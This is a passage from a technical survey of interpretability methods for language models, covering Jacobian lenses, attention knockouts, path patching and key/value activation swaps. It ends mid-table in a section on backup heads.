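Yoo does not claim that the remainder isolates routing, and notes that it may also contain nonlinear effects that the chosen class of map cannot express. A perfectly flexible map with unlimited data would miss only what attention brings in and the MLP's response to it. This is because two positions that enter a layer with identical vectors can leave with different vectors only if their attention outputs differ, just as a difference between two runs must first arrive through attention.

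Even this ideal map would absorb any routed content that it could predict from the current vector. In encyclopedia articles, for example, "States" usually follows "United". A head that copies the previous token will bring nearly the same content to "States" each time, and a tokenwise map can learn to add that content without reading any other position. The ideal remainder is the unpredictable part of routing:

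$$a_t = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid x_t]}_{\text{absorbed by the map}} + \underbrace{a_t - \mathbb{E}[a_t \mid x_t]}_{\text{left in the remainder}}$$

Choosing neighbours by similarity makes this worse in deeper layers. A vector there already contains information about its context, so its neighbours tend to come from similar contexts, where attention is likely to bring in similar content.

Real maps are also far from ideal, so local content ends up in the remainder. Yoo's comparison of local linear maps with small MLPs shows how large this effect can be. The table groups the results by how poorly the maps fit the layer transitions.

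| Fitting error | Error, linear / MLP | Output change (KL), linear / MLP | Correlation, linear / MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.18 / 0.26 | 0.0006 / 0.0013 | 0.80 / 0.62 |
| Middle | 0.43 / 0.46 | 0.0027 / 0.0019 | 0.59 / 0.56 |
| High | 0.62 / 0.57 | 0.0075 / 0.0025 | 0.06 / 0.53 |

In the group with the largest errors, the MLP's error is only slightly smaller than the linear map's, but it does a third as much damage to the output. Since the MLP also has no access to other positions, most of the damage in this group came from the linear map's limitations, and a better position-blind function could repair it. The size of the linear remainder hardly predicts the damage in this group, although one would expect routing to matter most here.

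The remainder from a linear fit can even include content that the layer did not change. The vectors in these models have at least 512 entries, so 64 neighbours determine the map in at most 64 directions, and the standard least-squares solution sends all others to zero. Suppose a layer returns its input unchanged, and the two neighbours are $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$. The fitted map copies the first two coordinates and discards the third. For the vector $(1,0,1)$, it predicts $(1,0,0)$ and leaves a remainder of $(0,0,1)$, although no information has moved.

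The Mamba results are inconclusive because recurrent states also move information between positions. A more direct test would record the exact attention terms from other positions and measure how much of the remainder they account for. Without that test, a large remainder is a reason to examine a layer more closely, but it provides little evidence of what the layer does.

### Predicting several layers ahead

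A map can also span several layers. In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) fitted linear maps that predict a position's vector $k$ layers later in Gemma 2 2B, to distinguish the features a later layer only carries forward from those it computes. They took the features from sparse autoencoders, projected the real and predicted vectors onto each feature's direction, and calculated $R^2$, the share of the feature's variance that the map predicts.

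Many features at layer 10 had an $R^2$ above 0.95 when the map spanned one or four layers. Fewer did over longer spans, or when the target was layer 20. Szablewski and Masiak also estimated how many dimensions take part in this linear transfer:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \rho_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^4}$$

Here the $\rho_i$ are the canonical correlations, which measure how well the best-matched pairs of directions in the two layers predict each other. For target layer 10, this effective dimension was 2,198 out of 2,304 over one layer, 1,453 over seven and 1,291 over ten. Replacing the vectors at 5 of 256 positions with predictions from ten layers earlier raised perplexity 7.1% as much as setting those vectors to zero did.

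High scores are easy to get because the residual stream carries old content forward. Suppose a feature has a variance of 100, and the layer adds an unrelated change with a variance of 4. A map that copies its input and ignores the layer will have an $R^2$ of $1 - 4/104$, or about 0.96. This score is good evidence that the feature persisted, but the map captures none of the update. A low score indicates that something new arrived, but not whether attention brought it or the MLP computed it. Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge that maps restricted to one position may miss routing through attention, and suggest fitting maps between positions that attention links.

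### Parallel and perpendicular parts

Instead of fitting a map, one can split each update by its direction relative to the vector that receives it. He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, write an update $\Delta$ to a vector $x$ as

$$\Delta = \alpha x + \Delta_\perp,\qquad \alpha = \frac{\Delta\cdot x}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

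The parallel part $\alpha x$ only lengthens or shortens the vector, while the perpendicular part turns it. Updates had substantial parallel parts throughout the depth of the models examined.

It would be a mistake to equate the parallel part with local processing and the perpendicular part with routing. If a position holds $(2,0)$, a head might bring $(1,0)$ from elsewhere and the MLP might add $(0,1)$. The routed contribution is then parallel and the local one is perpendicular. To study routing, He, Zhang and Yan first separated the position's own contribution from that of earlier positions, as in the exact split,

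$$o_t = A_{tt}v_t + c_t,\qquad c_t = \sum_{s<t} A_{ts}v_s$$

and then split $c_t$ into parts parallel and perpendicular to the position's own value $v_t$.

Separating a position's own contribution from the content routed from earlier positions made a large difference to benchmark scores. Suppose the position's own contribution is $(1,0)$ and earlier positions contribute $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Removing everything parallel to $(1,0)$ from the total leaves $(0,\,0.8)$, which erases the position's own contribution. Removing only the parallel part of the routed content leaves $(1,\,0.8)$. Across seven benchmarks, the first edit lowered the average scores of Qwen3-1.7B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B by 8 to 10 points. With the second edit, the drop was 1.5 points in the smaller model and about 0.1 in the larger one.

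Removing the perpendicular part instead raised Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity by tens of thousands, even though the position's own message stayed intact. Some asymmetry is unsurprising, because the parallel part occupies one direction and the perpendicular part can use all the others. Still, at least on these benchmarks, the model can mostly do without what other positions contribute along the receiving position's own value. This may not hold for long texts. On retrieval and reasoning tasks with Llama-3.2-3B, just halving the parallel part lowered scores by at most 0.2 points with 4,000 tokens of context but by up to 2.4 points with 12,000.

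He, Zhang and Yan also trained models of 296 million to 2.7 billion parameters from scratch with the parallel part of attention suppressed, and these models did better than ordinary ones. This suggests that the parallel part is partly a by-product of the architecture, though a model trained without it may route information differently.

### The Jacobian lens

The maps so far describe what usually follows a vector. Derivatives describe what would change if the vector were different, and so come closer to measuring an effect. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a readout of this kind, the Jacobian lens, mostly for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the Jacobian from a position's vector to the final vectors at that position and all later ones:

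$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial x_t^{(\ell)}}\right]$$

The average covers source positions $t$, target positions $t'$ and a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each. The result is one square matrix per layer. To read a vector, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's own output layer:

$$\mathrm{lens}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, x)\big)$$

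The highest-scoring tokens are words that the vector would, on average over contexts, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Each token also has its own direction in the residual stream, the corresponding row of $W_U J_\ell$, which serves for steering and ablation. (In their code, Gurnee and colleagues add up the effects on all target positions instead of averaging them. With prompts of equal length, this differs from an average over all pairs of positions only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes.)

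Two older methods use the same scheme with a different matrix. The logit lens applies the output layer directly, as if $J_\ell$ were the identity. The tuned lens fits a linear map and a constant at each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction. On one question with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color" in earlier layers, then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" almost from the start. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of the layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant, which is the same for every input. Evidently, a fitted map can predict a model's output well while ignoring the vector's contents.

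Fitted maps and averaged Jacobians would agree if activations followed a Gaussian distribution. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, point out that in this case Stein's lemma makes the average Jacobian equal to the slope of the best linear fit:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(x)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(x),x)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}$$

For $f(x)=x^3$ and a standard Gaussian $x$, the average derivative and the slope of the best linear fit are both 3. If $x$ is always either 1 or -1, the derivative is 3 at both points, but the best linear fit has a slope of 1 because $x^3 = x$. Real activations are far from Gaussian because they have a few extreme entries. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reject the least-squares interpretation for this reason. Yan and colleagues derive the resulting error themselves and estimate that it shrinks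 towards the last layers of Qwen3-8B.

Interventions support the view that the lens finds directions the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder, then swapped one item for another using each part separately, at equal strength. As in GPT-2, a part's share of the variance was a poor guide to its importance. The lens part made up only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

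### How much of the lens reflects other positions

Every term with $t' > t$ in the average is an effect of one position on another, so it involves routing. In a prompt of 128 tokens, these terms account for 8,128 of the 8,256 pairs with $t' \ge t$, or 98.4%.

Even the same-position terms depend partly on other positions, because a change to the vector at position 10 also changes its query, and so what position 10 reads from positions 1 to 9. Gurnee and colleagues tested a variant that blocks derivatives through queries and keys. This holds every attention pattern fixed and keeps only the effect on what heads copy, which corresponds to the first term in the single-head Jacobian that Xu and colleagues derived. They also tried lenses restricted to the same position, with attention between positions switched off, and lenses restricted to later positions. The variants gave broadly similar results,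 and freezing the attention patterns sometimes increased the effect of removing a lens direction.

Yan and colleagues measured the strength of each pair of positions in Qwen3-8B as the squared size of its Jacobian. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total strength. Some linked a position to itself or a near neighbour. Others formed lines in the plots, where one source position affected many later ones or one target position responded to many earlier ones. The source lines resemble the broadcasting sinks found in image models, but strength alone doesn't show whether these positions send useful content. Ostrow and colleagues excluded the first 16 positions from their lenses because attention sinks occur there.

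Yan and colleagues then built lenses from selected pairs. They used prompts in which the model must compute a known intermediate concept, and counted the layer and position combinations where this concept was among the lens's top ten tokens. They also counted how many consecutive layers, counting back from the last, showed the correct next token.

| Pairs used for the lens | Readouts with the concept | Layers with correct next token |
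|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 1.00 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 | 0.63 |

A lens built without any effects on later positions still finds the concept 91% as often as the full lens, and one built only from effects on later positions finds it 80% as often. Effects on the same position and on later positions must therefore run along similar directions in the residual stream. This makes the lens robust, but it also means that a word in the readout is not evidence of routing. If "red" appears in the readout at position 10, the vector there tends to promote "red", but the readout doesn't show which position "red" came from or whether position 10 will pass it on. These results come from one model and lenses fitted to 200 examples, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

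### What averaging can hide

An average can be zero even when every individual effect is large. Take the name at the second-to-last position in these two texts:

- "Lina is red, Niko is blue; Lina is"
- "Lina is blue, Niko is red; Lina is"

Moving the vector there from "Niko" towards "Lina" favours "red" over "blue" in the first text and "blue" over "red" in the second. If the effect on the difference between the two scores is $+M$ in half of all contexts and $-M$ in the other half, the average is

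$$\tfrac12 (+M) + \tfrac12(-M) = 0$$

however large $M$ is. The name decides the answer in both texts, but the averaged matrix contains no trace of its effect on the choice of colour.

Ostrow and colleagues give a general account of what survives. For a direction $v$ in the residual stream, let $K_{c,\tau}v$ be its effect in context $c$ on the final vector $\tau$ positions later. Their version of the lens leaves out the effect on the same position, so all of it involves routing. The length of the average effect is a product of three factors:

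$$\lVert J v\rVert = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}_{\text{magnitude}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}}_{\text{lag coherence}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau} K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}}_{\text{context coherence}}$$

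Magnitude is the typical size of the effect. Lag coherence is 1 if the effect is the same at every later position and falls if the effect changes direction from one position to the next. Context coherence measures the same agreement across texts. The name in the example has a magnitude of $M$ but a context coherence of 0, so its effect averages out across texts. A document's topic should score high on all three because it affects many later words in a similar way.

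Ostrow and colleagues checked these preferences in four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They fitted lenses on Wikipedia text and measured the three factors on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. All three factors declined steadily from the lens's strongest direction to its fiftieth, and were higher than for random directions. Because the product of the factors is high by definition on the texts used for fitting, the informative result is that the ordering carried over to other kinds of text. They also computed 768 individual Jacobians per model and found that the average matrix looked unlike the individual ones.

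In an experiment close to the $+M$ and $-M$ case, small transformers had to track several hidden states from a stream of tokens. For one state, each token showed either the true value or its opposite with equal probability, and the preceding token indicated which. In an ideal predictor, such a token's effect averages to exactly zero. In the trained transformers, this state's context coherence was well above zero, although the lens still ranked the state last. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers tend to extract information in a form that doesn't depend on context.

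If so, averaging may hide less in later layers. Once a head has copied "red" to the last position, the vector there supports "red" regardless of the rest of the text, and the lens can show it. Before that, the position holds the name, whose effect on the colour depends on the text. The lens is therefore better at showing content that attention has already retrieved than at finding the link that retrieved it. To find that link, a researcher needs to compute the Jacobian for the individual text or intervene on it.

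Averaging differently can recover some of what the average removes. Ostrow and colleagues multiply the effect at each distance by a rotating factor before averaging, which favours effects that alternate from token to token. In their small models, this variant picked out the fast-changing states that the standard lens suppresses. It doesn't help with effects that reverse between texts.

### Heads that relay lens-readable content

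The lens can also help identify individual routing components. Gurnee and colleagues searched Sonnet 4.5 for heads that copy lens directions from one position to another, and scored each head's OV matrix in two ways. Gain is the average length of $W_{OV}v$ over the lens directions $v$, divided by the same average for random directions. Label preservation measures whether $W_{OV}v$ resembles $v$ more than it resembles the lens directions of other words. A head that turns "red" into "blue" could have high gain but would have low label preservation.

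They ranked the heads by both scores, took each head's worse rank and kept the top 1%. They repeated the search with other sets of directions, including the lens directions after a random rotation, which preserves the angles between them. The heads selected for the real lens directions scored clearly higher on both measures than those selected for the rotated directions or for the outputs of MLP neurons. The heads selected for the real directions were concentrated in the first half of the layers where the lens gives meaningful readouts.

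These scores come from the weights, so they show what the heads could relay. To find out whether the model depends on them, Gurnee and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero at every position and compared the result with removing equally many random heads from the same layers:

| Measure | Relay heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 lens tokens that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
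| Positions where the predicted next token changed | 5% | 2% |

The change in the readout could still have a local cause, since removing a head's output also alters what later MLPs at the same position receive. In a second experiment, the researchers added a word's lens direction to the vectors of the user's message, told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, and asked it to report what it detected. The report comes later in the text than the message, so information about the word had to move between positions. The model named the word in 54% of trials. Removing the relay heads reduced this to 9%, while removing random heads did not lower it.

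This is the study's strongest evidence that particular heads move lens-readable content, but two other explanations are possible. Zeroing a head also removes content the lens can't read, and losing that content could cause the effect. The random heads matched the relay heads in number and layer, but may not have matched them in how much they normally write. Removing only the lens directions from the heads' outputs would be a more precise test.

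Gurnee and colleagues also compared all heads' weights with the lens directions. The directions matched the value and output matrices much more strongly than the query and key matrices. Lens-readable content therefore seems to be mainly what heads copy, and to have less influence on where they read. This fits the limits of averaging, because a direction that mainly determines which source a head reads will often have opposite effects in different texts.

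### Reading content in transit in Mamba models

In a transformer, the lens reads one position's vector at a time, so content on its way between positions is visible only before a head reads it or after it arrives. Mamba models keep this content in each layer's recurrent state $s_t$:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t,\qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

The term $A_t s_{t-1}$ carries earlier content forward, $B_t x_t$ adds the current token, and $y_t$ goes on towards the residual stream. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, fitted one Jacobian lens to the residual stream and another to the state, and compared how well they revealed known intermediate concepts. A score of 1 means that the lens always ranks the concept first. As a control, they shuffled the state's coordinates before combining the two readouts. These are the results for Mamba-2, with 2.7 billion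 parameters:

| Task | Residual stream | State | Both | Both, state shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Multilingual | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Order of operations | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Poetry | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Association | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Typing errors | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The state lens did better on every task, though on poetry the combined readout barely beat the shuffled control. In three other Mamba models, the state lens did better on four or five of the six tasks.

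The state after an update includes content from the current token as well as earlier ones. Wang and Reid therefore also read the state before the update, when it holds only earlier content. The overall pattern stayed the same except on typing errors, where the token at the readout position writes the correction into the state. For the other tasks, the concept must already have been in the state before the update.

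One prompt concerns the country north of the US state where the Space Needle stands. After Mamba-2 processes "Needle", both lenses show "Seattle", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. While the model processes "its northern border", "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 in the residual stream at every layer, then returns at the last position. In the state of one middle layer, it ranks first throughout. The residual stream alone could therefore suggest that the model had lost the concept and computed it again. This pattern doesn't always hold. For a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appeared late in the residual stream and never reached the top 100 in the state.

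Reading a concept was easier than changing how the model used it. Wang and Reid swapped the intermediate concept in two-step questions for another, in both the residual stream and the state, and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in only 6 or 7 of 90 trials in the Mamba models. In Pythia-2.8B, a transformer in which the lens recovered concepts better than the logit and tuned lenses did, the same kind of swap worked in 5 of 90. This is partly because the models are weak, as Pythia answered only 19 of the 90 original questions correctly. A stronger edit made the models much more likely to say the new concept when asked to name it, but in two-step questions they often gave the concept itself instead of the answer that follows from it. In Mamba-3, applying this edit to the state alone produced the right new answer in 16 of 90 trials, but applying it to both the state and the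 residual stream produced none.

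## Cutting attention links and swapping activations

The Mamba experiments show that an activation can reveal a concept even when swapping the concept rarely changes the answer. To find out whether an answer depends on a particular transfer between positions, an experimenter has to change that transfer during a run. Suppose that, in "Lina is red, Niko is blue; Lina is", a head at position 10 reads "red" from position 3. There are several ways to interfere with this head, and each tests something different:

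| Intervention | What the experimenter changes | What a changed answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout | Stops position 10 from attending to position 3 | The model used a direct link between them |
| Head patch | Replaces the head's whole output with its output in another run | The two outputs differ in a way that matters |
| Value patch | Replaces only the values the head reads | The copied content matters |
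| Key patch | Replaces only the keys the head reads | The choice of position matters |
| Path patch | Replaces an earlier head's output only where this head receives it | This head uses what the earlier head wrote |

The example shows the difference between patching keys and patching values. If the other run is "Lina is green, Niko is blue; Lina is", a value patch at position 3 makes the head copy "green" while still attending to the same position. If it is "Niko is red, Lina is blue; Lina is", a key patch at positions 3 and 7 makes the query for Lina match position 7, so the head copies "blue". Patching the head's whole output could change the answer in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish them.

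### Blocking attention

A knockout sets the score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, just as the causal mask does for later positions. The blocked position gets a weight of zero, but the weights must still sum to one. As *WISH* (2026) derives, blocking a set of positions $R$ raises every remaining weight by the same factor:

$$A'_{tk} = \frac{A_{tk}}{1-\sum_{j\in R}A_{tj}}$$

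In the earlier example, "red" had about 84% of the head's attention, "blue" had 4% and the other positions had 1.5% each. Blocking "red" raises "blue" to 25% and the others to about 9% each. If the model then answers "blue", the increased attention to "blue" may be part of the reason, along with the loss of "red".

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used knockouts to study how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They blocked attention from the last position to the subject's tokens across windows of nine layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the sentence lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. After further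 interventions, they proposed that early MLPs add facts about the subject at its last token, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position, and later heads then retrieve the matching fact from the subject.

The first step may differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token.

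Geva and colleagues blocked windows of layers because a neighbouring layer could otherwise move the same information. Even a wide window can miss a dependence if an earlier head has already copied "red" to the comma at position 4, since the last position can read it from there. The model may therefore have used information from the blocked position even when a knockout has no effect.

A knockout that has an effect still needs a control, because blocking a link disturbs the run even if the link carries nothing relevant. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how models choose among described options, therefore blocks one kind of link at a time and compares the effect with that of blocking other kinds in the same layers. For example, it blocks an option's marker from attending to that option's description, then compares the effect with that of blocking the same marker from attending to the other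 options.

Redirecting attention is a more specific test than blocking it, because experimenters can predict which new answer the model should give. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, the experimenters injected a vector at one of ten positions and asked the model which one they had changed. They then made one or two "router heads" attend to the token after a different position. Across the tested label formats, that position became the most frequent answer in all three models, although the effect was weaker in Gemma. They also patched in the router heads' outputs from a run with one injected position and the outputs of "gate heads", which influence whether the model reports any change, from a run with another. The model usually named the position injected in the router heads' run.

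### Patching a path between two heads

Replacing a head's output affects everything downstream, so it doesn't show which later component used it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, developed path patching to trace the circuit for repeated names in GPT-2 small. To test whether head 1 affects the query of head 2, the experimenter

1. runs the original prompt and a control prompt, and saves the activations;
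2. reruns the original with head 1's output from the control, holding all other heads at their original outputs, and records the query that head 2 would compute;
3. reruns the original once more, replaces only head 2's query with the recorded one, and lets everything after it respond normally.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 removes indirect routes through attention, but routes through MLPs remain. The control prompts had the same grammar but used three different names, so no name was repeated.

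Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, finding first the three name movers, then the four inhibition heads that feed their queries, and then the heads that detect the repetition. The resulting 26-head circuit kept 87% of the full model's average margin between the two names. UNPACK later recovered several of these connections from a single run, but the evidence that the model depends on them comes from the path patches.

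### Assembling a word from two tokens

A tokeniser may split a word into pieces, which the model then has to combine. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this in Llama2-7B by splitting words that its tokeniser normally keeps whole. They measured success by the cosine similarity between two late-layer vectors, the one at the word's last piece and the one for the unsplit word. The model recovers "poor" from "po" and "or" (0.91), but not "error" from "err" and "or" (0.48).

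These two words share their last piece, so both runs start with the same embedding there, and any difference at that position must first arrive through attention. Busigin and Pinter used 6,409 such pairs. At the last piece, they replaced the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) in the failed run with the one from the successful run. This raised the average similarity to the successful word from 0.43 to about 0.71, closing 53% of the gap, more than any other single component did.

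Patching attention in an early layer might close part of the gap for any two tokens, so a control experiment repeated the patch with ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for words split into several tokens and 6.2% for ordinary pairs.

A second set of pairs shared the first piece instead, as "folder" and "food" do. Here the same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%. Attention evidently brings in information about the first piece, which the MLP combines with information about the last piece. The attention effect came almost entirely from the values at the first piece, and patching queries, keys or attention patterns changed very little.

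The outcome here is the similarity between vectors rather than the model's answer, but it is related to the model's behaviour. In the fifth of words with the highest similarity, the split and unsplit versions led to the same next token 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

### Relay heads in a vision-language model

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) designed inputs so that the model's answer shows what a patch transferred. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, a row of panels that each contained a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. The two runs in each pair used different images and questions. The model would give a different letter depending on whether the patch copied the other run's answer, its requested shape, its layout or its pointer to a panel.

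The first experiment replaced the whole vector at the colon where the model gives its answer with the vector from another run. Replacing it at any layer up to 20 left the original answer unchanged in at least 99.6% of cases. Between layers 23 and 29, the model gave the letter that its own image showed in the panel selected by the other run. From layer 30, it mostly repeated the other run's letter. The vector at the colon therefore holds a pointer to the selected panel before it holds the answer.

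The model had already computed the pointer at the word for the shape. Patching the outputs of 16 "binding heads" at that word transferred the pointer in 85.9% of cases. The researchers also ranked heads separately by the effects of their queries and keys. Patching the queries of the top eight heads in the query ranking transferred the requested shape in 81.0% of cases, and patching the keys read by the top eight in the key ranking transferred the layout in 83.1%. Patching both the queries and the keys transferred the pointer in 95.0%.

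Another 16 heads, the relay heads, carry the pointer from the shape word to the colon. The main tests used 500 pairs that had played no part in selecting the heads:

| Intervention on the relay heads | Result |
|---|---|
| Patch the values they read | Pointer transferred in 87.5% |
| Patch their values at the shape word only | Pointer transferred in 47.3% |
| Block their attention from the colon to the text | Original answer kept in 7.8% (99.8% with random heads blocked) |
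| Give them alone access to a shape word with the new pointer | Pointer transferred in 89.0% |
| Patch the binding heads, but give the relay heads the original values | Original answer kept in 99.8% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence, because they show that the binding heads affect the answer almost entirely through the relay heads. The 47.3% is puzzlingly low compared with the 89.0%. This may be because the values in that test came from a run with a different shape word, so they differed in more than the pointer.

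### Are keys or values more important?

The effect came through the values in word assembly and in the relay heads, but through the queries and keys in the binding heads. Which part matters depends on what differs between the two runs. Gao and Gao (2026) show this within a single task in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They gave Qwen3-4B a list of sentences labelled "foo" or "bar" by class, such as praise or complaint, and asked for the label of a new sentence. They measured the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

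Exchanging the two labels throughout the prompt changed this margin by -7.18 nats. The values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the change. In the eight heads that distinguished the classes most sharply, patching the values changed the margin by -2.16 nats, while patching the keys changed it by +0.56, the opposite direction from the full exchange. Changing the class of one example sentence while keeping its label reversed the pattern, with the same heads' keys giving -0.55 nats and their values +0.10. So the values at each label token contain the label, which the heads copy, and the keys contain the class of the preceding sentence, which the heads use to find that token.

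Holding later components at their original inputs tests where the result goes. In one experiment, patching the outputs of twenty such "reader" heads changed the margin by -1.08 nats. Holding the inputs of attention in the last six layers shrank the change to -0.81, and also holding the inputs of the MLPs there shrank it to -0.39. About a quarter of the effect passed through late attention and two fifths through late MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, holding these inputs removed none of the effect, so reader heads of the same kind can have different connections in another model.

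In *Fixed-Interface State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) transferred an internal state that selects an operation such as addition or subtraction. In Qwen, replacing only the values at the operator token gave perfect accuracy, while replacing only the keys gave 19% in a strict version of the test. This is good evidence that the operation travels through the values at that token. It is weaker evidence that the values are specific to a particular example, since random keys and values reached 86% in one rerun.

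In GPT-2, both keys and values affected accuracy. With three operations, a transferred state gave 79.9% accuracy. Replacing its keys with those of a weaker baseline state reduced this to 72.3%, replacing its values reduced it to 61.1%, and replacing both reduced it to 54.1%, exactly the baseline's score. Under some conditions this exact match has to occur, so it isn't necessarily strong evidence.

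### A swap that must succeed

Gao and Gao consider two prompts $A$ and $B$ of equal length whose tokens differ only at positions in a set $S$, which excludes the final position. They prove that if the model runs on $B$, but the keys and values at the positions in $S$ are replaced at every layer with those from the run on $A$, the output equals the output for $A$.

Let $\tilde x_i^{(\ell)}$ be the vector at position $i$ in the patched run. The claim is that

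$$\tilde x_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{A,(\ell)}\qquad\text{for every } i\notin S \text{ and every layer } \ell$$

At the start, this holds because the two prompts have the same token at every position outside $S$. Now suppose it holds for the vectors that enter layer $\ell$. For a position $i$ outside $S$, the attention output depends on three things:

- the query at $i$, which matches run $A$ by assumption;
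- the keys and values at positions outside $S$, which match for the same reason;
- the keys and values at positions in $S$, which match because the experimenter has replaced them.

So the attention output at $i$ matches run $A$. The MLP uses only the vector at $i$, which now also matches, so the vector leaving the layer matches too. By induction, this holds at every layer, including at the final position, which determines the model's output.

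The proof works like the earlier one about where a difference between two inputs can first appear, and it doesn't depend on anything the model has learned. In the Lina sentence, if we run the control input, which has "green", and replace the keys and values at position 3 at every layer with those from the "red" run, the model must give the same output as for "red". This would also be true of a network with random weights or a model that never uses colours.

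Gao and Gao's full swap of the label tokens reproduced the -7.18 nats exactly, which they treat only as a check on their code. The exact match in GPT-2 may also be only a check of this kind. If Lu and colleagues replaced the keys and values at every layer after the point where the two states diverge, the joint replacement had to reproduce the baseline. Replacing the keys or values separately does not guarantee a match, so those results are more informative.

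Patches of whole vectors have similar trivial cases. Replacing the embeddings at all changed positions is the same as changing the prompt, and replacing the final position's vector after the last layer replaces the output. Only the results of patches between these extremes can show how a model works, such as the change from pointer to answer in the vision-language model.

### One position or many

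In the vision-language model, one position was enough because the pointer passes through the colon. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, found that one position was not enough when a prompt contains several examples of a task. They gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of one task, such as writing words in capitals, and tried to make it perform a second task by patching in activations averaged over ten prompts for the second task. Patching the last token of the examples, or the first token of the question, transferred the second task in 0% of cases at each of the 28 layers. Yet a simple classifier could identify the task from the last example token with 100% accuracy.

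The task information at that token was redundant. Zeroing the token's vector at layer 14 left the model's accuracy at 100%, presumably because the other examples still showed the task. When Cheng and Zhang patched many positions at layer 8, the result depended on which ones they included. For a patch from the capitals task into a task that repeats a word:

| Positions patched at layer 8 | Transfer |
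|---|---|
| All example tokens | 96% |
| Outputs of the examples | 94% |
| Inputs of the examples | 0% |
| Last example only | 0% |

The 96% transfer rate is for a favourable pair of tasks. Across all 56 pairs, patching the outputs transferred the task in 16.7% of cases on average, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Adding a full stop to the capitalised word reduced transfer to 0%. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the activations encode an output format rather than an abstract task. The exact arrangement of the activations seems to matter less than this conclusion suggests, because shuffling them among positions still gave 55% transfer, compared with 95% without shuffling in the same test.

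The proof above helps explain why transfer depends on the layer. In the earliest layers, replacing the vectors at all the example positions comes close to replacing the examples themselves. High transfer at layer 8 therefore mainly shows that later positions had not yet received much of the task information. Transfer was near zero by layer 16, so they had probably received it by then.

A part can also matter in one prompt even if patching its output into another prompt doesn't transfer its function. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads whose removal harmed a task and whose restoration repaired the damage. The task could also be identified from the heads' outputs. In about eight combinations of model and task, patching these outputs into other prompts didn't cleanly transfer the computation. The method may have missed transferable states,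 since it found them in only one of three versions of a model built as a positive control.

### Backup heads and effects that don't add up

Testing components one at a time can fail in two ways. Suppose two heads both support an answer. Either one might be enough, or the model might need both. The table shows how much of the answer an experimenter would lose by removing heads from a normal run, or regain by restoring them in a run where both have failed:

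| | Remove one | Remove both | Restore one | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
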